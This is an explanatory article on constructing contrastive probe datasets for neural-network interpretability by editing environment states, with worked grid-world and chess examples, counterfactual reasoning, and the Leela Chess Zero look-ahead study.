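# Building contrastive probe datasets by editing the state of an agent's environment

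## Probes, environment states and the need for matched pairs

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the world from a neural network's internal activations. The fact might be whether a king is threatened or a knight is pinned, for a chess program, or which files are locked, for a language model that uses tools.

Facts about an environment's state usually occur alongside other facts. A pinned knight usually comes with an enemy bishop, and a locked file usually comes with the command that locked it a few lines earlier. A probe that scores well on ordinary data may therefore be detecting the bishop or the command instead of the pin or the lock. One remedy is to create matched pairs by changing the fact of interest in a situation, keeping everything else the same as far as the rules allow, and comparing the two versions. Boards, simulators and folders of test files suit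 this well because a program can edit them directly.

### What the agent's world contains and what the agent gets

An agent is a program that receives information about an environment and chooses actions in it. The *environment state* is everything that is true of the agent's world at one moment, whether or not the agent observes it. The *observation* is what the model receives, such as a board encoding, an image, a list of moves or the output of a tool. The *history* is the earlier observations and actions that the model receives or remembers.

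*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a grid game whose state includes a full map and some hidden rules. The language model playing the game never receives either. At each step it gets a short text with its goal, a view of the squares around it, its energy, keys and score, and the available actions, along with a short history of its own earlier actions. If its character slips, the model receives a log line reporting a failed move and has to interpret it.

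Othello-GPT is a more extreme case, because its observation contains no board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studies this network, an eight-layer transformer that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal Othello moves from the preceding moves, without giving it the rules. If the network represents the position of the discs, it must have computed it from the move list.

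The *latent variable* is the one property of the state that the researcher wants the probe to read, such as whether a given Othello square holds a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. A variable can be latent even if the agent could work it out from its input. For example, a chess network that receives the whole board has enough information to identify a pin, but no input feature marks pins directly, so researchers have to test whether the network computes them.

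### The linear probe

A network processes its input in layers, and at each layer and each position in the input it produces a vector of numbers. That vector is the *activation*, written h. In Othello-GPT it has 512 entries. A linear probe consists of a second vector of the same length, the weights w, and one further number, b. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight, adds up the products, adds b, and takes the sign of

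w·h + b

The probe answers yes if w·h + b is above zero and no if it is below. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the answer depends on which side of a flat boundary h falls. Researchers fit w and b to states with known labels, usually by logistic regression, and keep the network's own weights frozen. For a variable with three values, the probe has three weight vectors and picks the value with the highest score.

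Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used this method with an agent that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain across the board. For each pattern of interest, they generated 2,500 boards, with and without the pattern. One pattern is the bridge, two pieces that the opponent cannot disconnect because blocking one link leaves another open. They recorded the activations at every layer, fitted one probe per layer, and measured accuracy on test boards. With a language model, the researcher must also choose which position in the text to probe. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, on the grounds that anything that influences the model's next token has to be present there.

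In Othello-GPT, a linear probe for "mine, yours or empty" reached 99.6% accuracy per square at its best layer. A linear probe reached only about 75% on the same activations and boards when the variable was defined as "black, white or empty". Nanda et al. found that guessing each square's most common value at that point in the game already gives 61.8%.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to 2015 work on word embeddings, with a parallel proposal for computer vision in 2016. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) later applied the method to a superhuman chess program and recovered many human chess concepts, although the program had never seen a human game. Belinkov also points out that a probe's score depends on the data used for probing as well as on the network and the probe, so changing the data can change the score even if the network stays the same.

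### How a probe can score 90% and read the wrong thing

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know whether a chess network's activations encode whether White's knight on c3 is pinned to the king on e1, so that moving the knight would expose the king to check. She collects 1,000 positions from ordinary games, half of them with the pin. The pinning piece is usually a black bishop on b4, so the bishop's presence is a nuisance variable, a property that tends to occur with the one she wants to study. In 90% of her positions, the pin and the bishop are either both present or both absent.

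| | Bishop on b4 | No bishop on b4 |
|---|---|---|
| Knight pinned | 450 | 50 |
| Knight not pinned | 50 | 450 |

In the 50 exceptions at the lower left, a white pawn on d2 is between the knight and the king. In the 50 exceptions at the upper right, a black queen on a5 pins the knight from further back along the same diagonal.

Suppose the fitted probe detects only the bishop's position and predicts "pinned" whenever the bishop is on b4. It would be correct 900 times out of 1,000.

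Next she builds 500 pairs of positions, some with the bishop on b4 and some with the queen on a5 instead. Within a pair the attacker stays where it is, and she switches the pin on or off by putting White's d-pawn on d4 or d2. Because the attacker is the same in both positions, the bishop probe gives the same answer for both. Only one of them has the pin, so the probe gets exactly one position right in each pair, or 50% of the positions and 0% of the pairs.

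The argument also applies outside chess. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proves the general version for paired worlds. A deterministic decoder that receives only what is identical across a pair must return the same answer for both worlds, so when the correct answers differ, its accuracy cannot exceed 50%. (Chance level for whole pairs is harder to determine, since the two answers within a pair need not be independent.) Sion notes that the bound rules out only the inputs that the pair holds fixed, so a probe that read whether d2 is occupied would still pass all 500 knight pairs. To detect such a probe, she needs some pairs that break the pin another way, for instance by castling the king off the diagonal with d2 left empty.

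A real probe may rely on the bishop even when the pin can also be read from the activations, if the bishop has the larger effect on them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar experiment on synthetic data. The label and a spurious attribute agreed in 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only 50% of the test set. When the spurious feature was scaled up by a factor of five, logistic regression relied on it and test accuracy fell. The fitting procedure favors small weights, and a feature with a wide spread can separate most examples with a small weight. Logistic regression then uses the noise dimensions to fit the 10% of training examples where the attribute and label disagree.

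The proposed remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same spread and no two are correlated. It gave nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples, and it still helped when there were more. Whitening takes little compute, and the researcher can apply it without knowing about the bishop. But no rescaling can separate two variables that agree in every example, and the researcher can only find out whether whitening worked by testing on examples where the variables disagree.

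The problem also occurs in trained networks. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object in an image classifier. For each object, such as a horse, they collected images without horses that the probe had misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe with those images as the positive examples. The second probes averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for the standard probes. The scores are close partly because the first probe selected the second's training images. Even so, a probe can evidently get most of the way to a standard probe's accuracy without training on any examples of its target.

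*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) fitted probes for whether a file is locked, using tool-using language-model agents that issue commands over many turns. The probes' accuracy was 0.92 to 0.96 just after a lock value had appeared in the text, but only 0.55 to 0.70 five turns later. A crude rule that returned the last value written for the file showed the same decline, and overall the probes had no clear advantage over a classifier that read only the visible transcript. These results are roughly what one would expect if the probes pick up a recent mention of the lock, but they don't prove it. Pairs with the same last mention and different true lock states would be a far more direct test.

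### Minimal pairs and their three uses

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in the latent variable and in as little else as the rules allow. Researchers use these pairs in three ways.

One use of matched pairs is to fit a probe. If both members of every training pair have the bishop in the same place, the bishop's position doesn't predict the label, so putting weight on it doesn't improve the fit. The probe may still learn to detect whatever the edit itself changes every time (the pawn on d2, in the example).

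Matched pairs can also test a probe that was fitted on other data. The researcher freezes the probe's parameters w and b, runs both members of each pair through the network, and counts the pairs in which the probe classifies both members correctly. A probe that does well on ordinary games but badly on the pairs has probably been relying on something that the pairs hold fixed, though it may just do badly on unfamiliar positions.

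The third use is activation patching, which tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. A probe cannot settle this because, as Belinkov stresses, it may find information that the network never uses. In activation patching, the researcher replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another and sees whether the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps. The researcher chooses two similar inputs that differ in a key fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and checks how far the prediction has moved from Rome towards Paris. A pair of chess positions can be used in the same way, with the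 researcher checking for a change in the network's move preferences instead of the predicted city.

Copying an activation from the run with the behaviour of interest (the clean run) into the other (the corrupted run) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If the behaviour needs two components at once, restoring one alone does not bring it back, but corrupting either one removes it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two inputs, so if a pair differs in several ways, the result reflects all of them together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends corrupted inputs that look like ordinary ones, since a model may behave oddly on unusual inputs. For a game, that is a reason to prefer edited positions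 that legal play could reach.

### From sentences to simulators

Minimal pairs come from linguistics. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" differ by one letter, but only the first is grammatical. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) used grammar templates to generate 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs, and tested whether language models give the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The majority human judgement matched the labels 96.4% of the time.

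Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea more widely in language processing. They asked the experts behind each dataset to make small changes to its test items by hand, so that the right answer changed. Across ten datasets, model performance fell by up to 25%. Scoring by pairs derives from their strictest measure, which gives credit only if the model is right on every member of a set. They also point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can reveal a problem with a model but can't rule out failures on variations that nobody tried.

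Gardner and colleagues recommended hand editing because a program that could reliably change the right answer to a question about a text would usually have to be able to do the task already. A rule-based simulator removes that obstacle. *Playing Dumb* (2026) computes labels for 172 yes-or-no concepts directly from the current chess position, without annotators or search. In the file-lock study, replaying the commands recovered every lock state exactly.

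The drawback is that the environment's rules tie variables together. A linguist can change "annoy" to "annoys" and leave every other word alone, but two chess positions can't differ only in a pin. To unpin a knight, at least one piece has to be in a different place, and the knight can then usually move. Changes that the rules impose in this way are *forced changes*, and much of the skill in building a dataset lies in finding them before training a probe, which might otherwise detect them instead of the intended variable.

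The work goes in this order:

1. Specify the latent variable precisely enough for a program to compute it, and list what must change along with it.
2. Edit the state, the history or the records behind the agent's tools to give the variable its other value.
3. Audit the pairs, checking that the labels are right, that the states are legal, and that whatever was supposed to stay fixed did.
4. Fit the probe, keeping all variants of one base situation on the same side of the split between training and test data.
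5. Score it by pairs as well as by single states, next to simple rules that read only the nuisance.
6. Interpret the score in light of what the edits changed and what they held fixed.

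## Choosing the variable and listing what changes with it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent in a small grid world represents a door as open. Before she edits anything, she has to decide what "open" means, since a shut door might be unlocked or light enough to push. She writes down the variable's name, its values, here *open* and *closed*, and a function that takes the environment state and returns one of these values. The function has to read the full state and not the observation, because the agent may not be able to see the door. If the function returns no value for some states, she changes the definition or leaves those states out.

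Writing the function also shows whether the environment stores the variable directly or whether the variable depends on other parts of the state. A simulator typically stores a door's status in a field that a program can overwrite. A pin in chess has no such field, so a program can only create or remove a pin by moving, adding or removing pieces.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, discuss the same difficulty with cholesterol. In their simplest version, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, so an instruction to raise the total is ambiguous about which to raise. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts how experimenters used diets to raise or lower total cholesterol and came to opposite conclusions about heart disease, because LDL is harmful, HDL is protective, and a diet can raise the total through either one. For a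 variable like this, the researcher should record which parts of the state each edit changes and, as with the knight pairs, use several kinds of edit.

She then sorts every other property of the environment into three lists. Properties she *holds fixed* have the same value in both members of a pair but can differ between pairs. *Forced changes* differ within a pair because the rules tie them to the variable. Properties that are *free to vary*, such as floor color, can take any value in either member as long as the value is unrelated to the label.

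### Why some properties can't stay fixed

Write v for the latent variable and u for everything else in the state that a program can set independently of v. In the grid world, v is the door's status, and u includes the walls and the positions of the agent and the goal. Other properties, such as the length of the shortest path to the goal, follow from v and u by the rules. Call these derived properties d:

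d = g(v, u)

The observation x can depend on all of these and on what happened earlier:

x = O(v, u, d, history)

O may leave some of them out. For instance, an agent with a narrow field of view may receive nothing that depends on the door. If x is identical for both members of a pair, a probe cannot tell them apart, and Sion's 50% limit applies.

Suppose we change v to v₁ in a base state (v₀, u₀) and leave u fixed. The derived property d then goes from g(v₀, u₀) to g(v₁, u₀). If g depends on v at u₀, these values differ, and d can't be set separately to restore the old one. In a numerical example from Beckers and colleagues, nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because 120 + 70 is 190.

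Software can hide this problem. A simulator may store a copy of the path length, or record the door twice, as a field and as a tile on the map. A program can then overwrite one copy and leave the other, producing a state that the rules don't permit. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar failure in a model that contains temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If an equation fixes the Celsius value at 35, the model has no solution when the Fahrenheit value is set to 104, which is 40°C. Their remedy is to disconnect the Celsius value from its equation so that it can follow the Fahrenheit one. In a simulator, the equivalent is to change the door in one place and recompute everything that depends on it.

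There are two legitimate ways to keep d the same. The researcher can look for base states in which g(v₀, u₀) = g(v₁, u₀), so that closing the door happens to make no difference to the path. Or she can make a *compensated edit*, which changes v to v₁ and also changes u₀ to some u₁, chosen so that

g(v₁, u₁) = g(v₀, u₀)

Compensation makes u differ within the pair, so a probe could learn to detect that difference instead of the door's state. Changing u may also alter other derived properties that closing the door would not have affected.

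### The door and the goal

An invented example uses a grid with eight columns and four rows, where (3, 1) means column 3, row 1. The agent starts at (1, 1). A wall fills column 3 except for a door at (3, 1) and a permanent gap at (3, 4). The goal is at (5, 1), straight ahead through the door.

| State | Door | Goal | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | open | (5, 1) | 4 steps |
| B | closed | (5, 1) | 10 steps |
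| C | open | (8, 4) | 10 steps |

The door is the only thing edited between A and B. Comparing them isolates the effect of closing the door together with all its consequences, including the longer path, so a probe that reads only path length can tell A from B.

B and C are a compensated pair. The door differs but the path is 10 steps in both, so a probe that tracks only path length must give the same answer for both and get one wrong. However, the goal has also moved, so a probe that tracks the goal's position could get both right.

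The door is open in both A and C, but the path length and the goal's position differ, so comparing the two states isolates the probe's response to those nuisance variables. A good door probe gives the same output for both states. If the output changes, something other than the door must be responsible.

A path-length probe passes the first comparison and fails the other two, and a goal-position probe passes only the comparison of B with C. But a probe can pass all three by combining the two nuisance variables, path length and goal position. Let L be 1 if the path is long and 0 if it is short, and let G be 1 if the goal is at (8, 4) and 0 if it is at (5, 1). The rule "closed if L − G is above ½" is correct for A, B and C without using the door. A linear probe could learn this rule because it is linear.

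To catch this rule, the researcher adds a state D, with the door closed and the goal at (8, 4). The shortest path is still 10 steps, because one of the shortest routes goes through the gap at (3, 4). L − G is therefore 0, and the rule wrongly gives "open". C and D are the cleanest pair, because they have the same path length and the same goal and differ only in the door. But a network trained to reach goals quickly may not learn to represent a door that doesn't affect path length. If a probe fails on C and D but succeeds elsewhere, it may have been reading a nuisance variable, or the network may only represent doors that affect path length.

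It is therefore worth generating all four states from each layout, and many layouts with the goal in different places. With the four states alone, short paths would still occur only with open doors. Adding a closed-door state with the goal at (2, 4), on the agent's side of the wall and four steps away, helps correct that.

### The usual forced changes

Edits tend to change other derived properties besides path length. Suppose the agent has moved one step, to (2, 1), and is next to the door. The goal is at (5, 1), and the agent loses one point per step.

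| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | left, up, right | left, up |
| Value (total future reward with best play) | −3 | −9 |
| Best move | right | up |
| Reward for the next step | −1 | −1 |
| Position from which the agent makes its next observation | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

The reward for the next step happens to be the same, but the rewards over the whole episode differ because the journey takes six more steps when the door is closed. In a game that penalizes bumping into doors, the immediate reward for trying to go right would also differ.

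Value and best move need particular care. Many game-playing networks are trained to output one or both, so the activations very likely contain them in an easily readable form. A probe for almost any fact that matters to the game can partly succeed by reading how well the agent is doing. Compensating for value alone isn't enough, because two states with equal values can have different best moves. The researcher then has to compensate for both, or at least report which one still differs.

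Later observations change because the two agents soon act differently. Once one has gone through the doorway and the other has turned up towards the gap, they see different squares and have different histories. The simplest precaution is to record activations at the first observation after the edit. If she needs activations from a later moment, she can make both agents take the same actions, as long as those actions are legal in both states. Going up is legal here whether or not the door is open.

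A researcher is unlikely to think of every forced change in advance, so it helps to edit a few hundred states, compute every available derived property before and after, and list the ones that differ. Properties that change in every pair are the most serious confounds. If a property changes in only some pairs, she can often hold it fixed by keeping only the pairs in which it stays the same.

### Editing the present or replaying the past

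The edits so far don't account for the agent's history. Suppose the agent passed the door three steps ago, saw that it was open, and still has that observation in its history. The researcher can close the door now by overwriting the field and leaving the history as it is, or she can change something earlier and rerun the simulator from that point.

The same choice comes up whenever someone asks what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still angry. If we leave the quarrel in place, Jack wouldn't help if Jim asked him today. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Revising the past in this way is called *backtracking*. Lewis thinks people sometimes backtrack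 but normally keep the past as it was.

In his account of the normal case, the past stays exactly the same until shortly before the change. Then a small miracle brings the change about, and the ordinary laws apply again from there. In his main example, President Nixon presses a nuclear button that he did not press in reality, because a few extra neurons fire in his brain, contrary to the laws of nature. Overwriting the door field has the same form, since the door closes for no reason and the simulator then applies its usual rules.

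The missing cause makes no difference to a model that receives only the current state. If the model also has a transcript or a memory, the edited state contradicts that history, and the contradiction may affect the activations. If the researcher always starts with an open door and closes it, only the closed-door member of each pair contradicts its history. A probe could then score well by detecting the contradiction rather than the door's state. She can remove this correlation by starting half of the pairs with a closed door and opening it.

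She might also try to correct the history by hand. Lewis considers a version of the Nixon story in which a second miracle removes all traces of the button press, including the fingerprint, the click on the tape, Nixon's memories, the warmth in the wire and the light that has already left through the window. He concludes that diverging from the actual course of events takes a far smaller miracle than returning to it. An agent's history contains fewer traces, but an open door may have affected an image, a distance reading and the agent's choice of route, and it would be easy to miss one of them.

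Lewis does allow a short transition before the change. Nobody can strike a match while it is still a foot from the striking surface, so the immediate past has to differ a little. For the door, the transition could be one extra step in which another character closes it while the agent watches. This keeps the history consistent but adds a recent event that reveals the door's status, much like the recent mentions that may have helped the file-lock probes.

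The alternative is to replay the past. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work out a formal account in which the laws stay intact and the background conditions change. Their example has three equations:

X = U₁

Y = X + U₂

Z = X + Y + U₃

U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the background conditions. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3?

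An intervention overwrites Y and leaves everything upstream unchanged, so X is still 1 and Z becomes 3. Backtracking must reach Y = 3 by changing the background conditions. Raising U₂ to 2 gives the same result as the intervention. Raising U₁ to 2 instead makes X = 2 and Z = 4, and splitting the change equally between U₁ and U₂ gives Z = 3.5. There are infinitely many other solutions. But if the second equation were just Y = X, no solution would make Y differ from X.

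Replays in a simulator behave similarly. A replay that ends with the door closed may also change something earlier, such as whether the agent picked up a key, and the key may affect things that the door doesn't. There may be many replays that end with the door closed, or none. Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among the possibilities with a probability distribution that can favor background conditions close to the original ones. A crude version for a simulator is to take the replay with the fewest changed actions. However, closeness is partly a matter of judgement. In their example, Z is nearer to 3 or to 4 depending on whether one is more reluctant to change U₁ or U₂.

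*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) illustrates what can go wrong. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. Billy's throw normally wouldn't count as a cause, since the bottle would have shattered without it. But suppose the closest alternative in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither of them throws. Then the bottle survives, and Billy's throw counts as a cause. Similarly, if one early change both closes the door and takes away the key, a difference in the activations may be due to the key. The researcher can guard against this by rejecting any replay that alters something on her fixed list.

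Replaying a game with a changed move can alter less of its history than a changed present would in Lewis's deterministic universe, where a world with a different present and no miracles has to differ from ours at every earlier moment. In a simulator, the players' moves and the random seed come from outside the rules, so a replay can match the original exactly up to the first changed move. If that move comes late, the two histories are nearly the same.

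Editing the present is usually better when the model receives only the current state, because it changes less. If the model receives a history, replays keep its input consistent and probably closer to its training data. Making some pairs of each kind is worthwhile if the simulator is fast enough, because a probe that does well on both is unlikely to depend only on contradictions with the history or only on changes in the past.

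### Listing the variables in a factored model

A *Markov decision process* is a model consisting of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It is *factored* if each state is a list of values for separate variables, such as position, speed and door status. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson et al., 2023) uses a factored model to generate variants of a recorded episode and judge whether a self-driving car behaved as though it intended a collision. The procedure works just as well for listing what an edit may change.

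In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. They vary where the slippery stretch begins and ends, how slippery it is, how cautious the pedestrian is, and whether the truck blocks the view. Each variable has a stated range. The slipperiness factor, for example, was 2.5 in the recorded episode and can be anything from 1 to 4 in the variants. For each state they also compute how much the choice of driving policy could affect the probability of a collision. This averaged 0.18 in the recorded episode and about 0.50 after they added 20 variants. It is a derived property in the sense used above, because it changes with the road and truck variables and is not set directly.

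Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, sets out a later version in which *integral* variables keep their recorded values at every step and *peripheral* variables get new ones. (The 2023 paper uses the two labels the other way round, so it is safer to write "kept" or "varied" next to each variable.) The peripheral variables are features of the surroundings that stay constant during an episode. A program generates a variant in three steps:

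1. Copy the integral variables from the recorded episode, step by step.
2. Give each peripheral variable a new value within its permitted range, where a range of zero holds the variable fixed.
3. Check every transition, and discard the variant unless some action could lead from each state to the next with a probability above zero.

(The published formula requires the change to be strictly smaller than the range, so a program should use "at most" instead, or a range of zero will exclude even the original value.)

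The scheme has no separate label for changes forced by other changes. Cano Córdoba counts the pedestrian's visibility as integral and the truck's position as peripheral, but moving the truck out of the way would normally make the pedestrian visible. A researcher building pairs needs a third label for properties like visibility, which the program recomputes after each edit instead of copying or setting them.

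In the grid world, the agent's position would be integral and the door peripheral. Suppose the agent has walked from (1, 1) to (1, 2) to (2, 2) without going through the door. The program can keep all three positions and have the door closed from the start. Every step is still possible, so the two versions share the whole route and neither breaks the grid world's rules. If the agent had gone through the doorway, closing the door would make that step impossible, and the program would discard the variant.

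The check covers only the states. If the agent saw the door on the way, the program also has to re-render the agent's earlier observations. The check accepts any action that could connect two states, so if the history includes the agent's actions, a further check has to confirm that the recorded actions would still have led to the same positions.

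## Editing a board that the model is shown directly

Chess networks usually receive the whole board as input, so they are the simplest models to build contrastive pairs for. Moving a piece changes both the state and what the model observes. A program that knows the rules can recompute everything that depends on the piece, so the hard part is deciding which piece to move and where.

### Switching a pin on and off

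Suppose the latent variable is whether White's knight on e4 is pinned to the king on e1. Chess networks may well represent pins, because *Chessformer* (2026) reports that many internal features of Maia-3, a chess-playing network, correspond to tactical patterns such as pins and forks and are most active on the squares involved.

In the four positions below, White has only a king on e1 and a knight on e4. Black has a king on g8, one rook and one pawn, and it is White's turn.

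| Position | Black rook | Black pawn | Knight pinned? | King moves | Knight moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e8 | a7 | yes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | d8 | a7 | no | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | c8 | a7 | no | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | e8 | e6 | no | 5 | 8 | 13 |

A king on e1 can move to five squares and a knight on e4 can move to eight, so White has 13 legal moves if nothing interferes. In position 1 the knight can't move, because every knight move leaves the e-file and exposes the king to the rook. The king keeps all five moves, since the knight blocks the rook's path to e2.

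Position 3 is a better partner for position 1 than position 2 is, although the rook moves two squares instead of one. Moving the rook from e8 to d8 breaks the pin, but the rook then attacks d1 and d2, so the king can't move to either square. A probe could then distinguish positions 1 and 2 by how many safe squares the king has. With the rook on c8, the king keeps its five moves, and the only change in White's mobility is that the knight gains the eight moves the pin had taken away.

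A probe could still separate positions 1 and 3 without detecting a pin, by detecting whether a black rook is on the same file as White's king. Position 4 tests for this. The rook, knight and king are lined up as in position 1, but the pawn on e6 blocks the rook, so the knight can move. A probe that detects only the alignment wrongly classifies the knight as pinned.

The four positions also don't distinguish a pinned knight from one that is merely under attack. A pinning piece always attacks the piece it pins, and the rook attacks the knight only in position 1, so a probe for "the knight is under attack" would get all four right. To test for this, the researcher can go back to position 1 and move White's king from e1 to f1. The rook still attacks the knight, but the knight is free to move, and White again has 5 + 8 = 13 legal moves.

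She should also check the best moves. In position 1, White loses the knight for nothing, because it can't move and the king can't reach a square that defends it. In position 4, White can play the knight to f6, giving check and attacking the rook. The same fork is available when White's king is on f1, but not when the rook is on c8. Putting Black's king on h8 in every position removes the fork without changing any move counts. The difference in White's prospects between a pinned and a free knight is harder to remove, and she would need to add other pieces to compensate for it.

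Even with the fifth position, one layout isn't enough. A linear rule that adds a point for a rook on e8, subtracts one for a pawn on e6 and subtracts one for a king on f1 sorts all five positions correctly, but it couldn't detect a bishop pinning a rook on a diagonal. The pairs need to include pins on files, ranks and diagonals all over the board, with some kinds held out for testing.

### Letting a program find the edits

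Making such edits by hand is slow, and an edit that works in one position may do nothing in the next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) introduced an automatic procedure. The paper examines whether the neural network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, represents moves beyond the one it is about to play. The network (Leela, for short) is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares and outputs a probability for every legal move. The engine normally combines the network with a search through possible continuations, but Jenner and colleagues used the network alone.

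The dataset started as 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. The filter compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if Little Demon 2 gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, Leela gave each of them at least 50%, and Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. The remaining 22,500 puzzles are hard for a weak network but solved by Leela, and the opponent's reply in them is fairly obvious.

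For each puzzle, the program looks for an edited board as follows:

1. Generate candidates by adding one pawn of either color to an empty square, removing one pawn, or moving one piece other than a pawn to any empty square. Each candidate has a single edit.
2. Drop illegal boards, such as those in which the player who has just moved is in check. A typical position has a few hundred candidates left.
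3. Keep a candidate only if Leela's probability for the old best move falls below 10%.
4. Drop it if the weak network's log odds for that move fall by more than 0.2.
5. Drop it if Leela's value for the board, measured as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, rises by more than 0.1.
6. From the candidates that remain, take the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

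The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A fall of 0.2 in the log odds is small, lowering a probability of 10% to about 8.3%. In the last step, the program measures change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and is zero only if the two are identical.

Steps 3 and 4 are the main filters. Together they select edits that make a strong network rate the old best move much lower but hardly change a weak network's rating of it. Adding an enemy pawn that directly guards the move's target square would fail step 4, because the weak network would also rate the move lower. Step 5 removes boards where the old move is rated lower only because the edit made a much better move available, such as capturing a queen left where White can take it.

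Jenner and colleagues used these pairs for activation patching. They copied the activations for one square in one layer at a time from the edited board into the original, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The boards differ only at h6, so patching that square has the largest effect in an early layer. In the middle layers, the largest effect comes from patching h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in the late layers it comes from patching g6, the target of Leela's next move.

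The pattern held across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest drop in each puzzle from patching any other square except the edited square and the first move's target. These drops averaged 0.55, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 37%. The comparison is strict because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever of about 61 others had the largest effect.

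### Turning patching pairs into a probe set

The study's best-known result, a probe that predicts the target square of the third move with 92% accuracy, comes from the unedited puzzles rather than these pairs. Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of those puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. The probe is given the target square of the first move and uses Leela's activations to predict that of the third. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a randomly initialized copy of Leela, so the 92% depends on what Leela has learned. But no one had edited the test boards to give similar positions different third moves, so the probe may use something that merely tends to accompany the right square.

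The edited boards can't serve as a probe set without further work, because the edits don't all change the same latent variable. One edit may add a pawn that guards a key square, and another may open an escape route for the king. The only effect they reliably share is that the old best move is no longer good. To probe for pins, a researcher would have to run a labeling function on the original and edited boards and keep only the pairs in which the pin appears or disappears. To probe for the third move, she would have to run an engine on each edited board to find its new best line, and keep the pair only if that line is also clear-cut and has a different third move.

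Labeling functions for chess are easy to obtain. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, wrote rules to check what individual features in a newer Leela network respond to. One feature seemed to mark enemy pieces that a friendly pawn could capture. The rule held in 97.0% of the feature's activations, and the feature was active in 86.6% of the cases that fitted the rule. These figures come from ordinary games, where a pawn that attacks a piece can usually capture it. Edited pairs in which the attacking pawn is sometimes pinned would show whether the feature tracks the attack or the legal capture.

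A probe can also learn to detect odd-looking boards, because the original board always comes from a game and its partner always contains an artificial change. As with the door, the researcher should edit in both directions, breaking the pin in half of her pairs and creating it in the other half. She also needs *placebo edits*, changes similar in size and location that neither create nor break a pin. For example, if breaking a pin usually means adding a pawn, some boards should get an extra pawn next to the line between the attacker and the king, where it blocks nothing.

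A probe set also needs several kinds of edit, as the knight pairs did, so the program should keep more than the one edit per position that it keeps in step 6.

Step 2 removes boards that break the rules, but some boards that pass such a check could never arise in a game. For instance, White can't have pawns on a2, b2 and a3 at once, because the pawns on a2 and b2 have never moved and a pawn on a3 must have come from one of those two squares. A program that adds pawns at random will sometimes produce this arrangement, and a check of the present position alone won't detect it.

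### What selection by behavior does to the result

Several of the filters select boards by how a network responds to them. Patching requires some selection of this kind, because copying activations from the edited board reveals little if the edit doesn't change Leela's output. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few examples and did not tune them on the interpretability results, so they weren't picking boards that happened to support their conclusion.

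The same filters can inflate a probe's score. Suppose a network represents a pin in 700 of 1,000 pairs. Breaking the pin changes the network's preferred move in 560 of those 700. The preferred move also changes in 60 of the other 300 pairs, because moving the rook changes more than the pin. A researcher who keeps only the pairs with a changed move has 620 left, and the network represents the pin in 560 of them, or 90%. The score of a probe that accurately reflects the network would then suggest that the network nearly always represents pins, when the true figure is 70%.

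The filter on the weak network adds another bias. If the weak network also responds to pins, breaking a pin will tend to change its output, and step 4 will discard many of the clearest examples.

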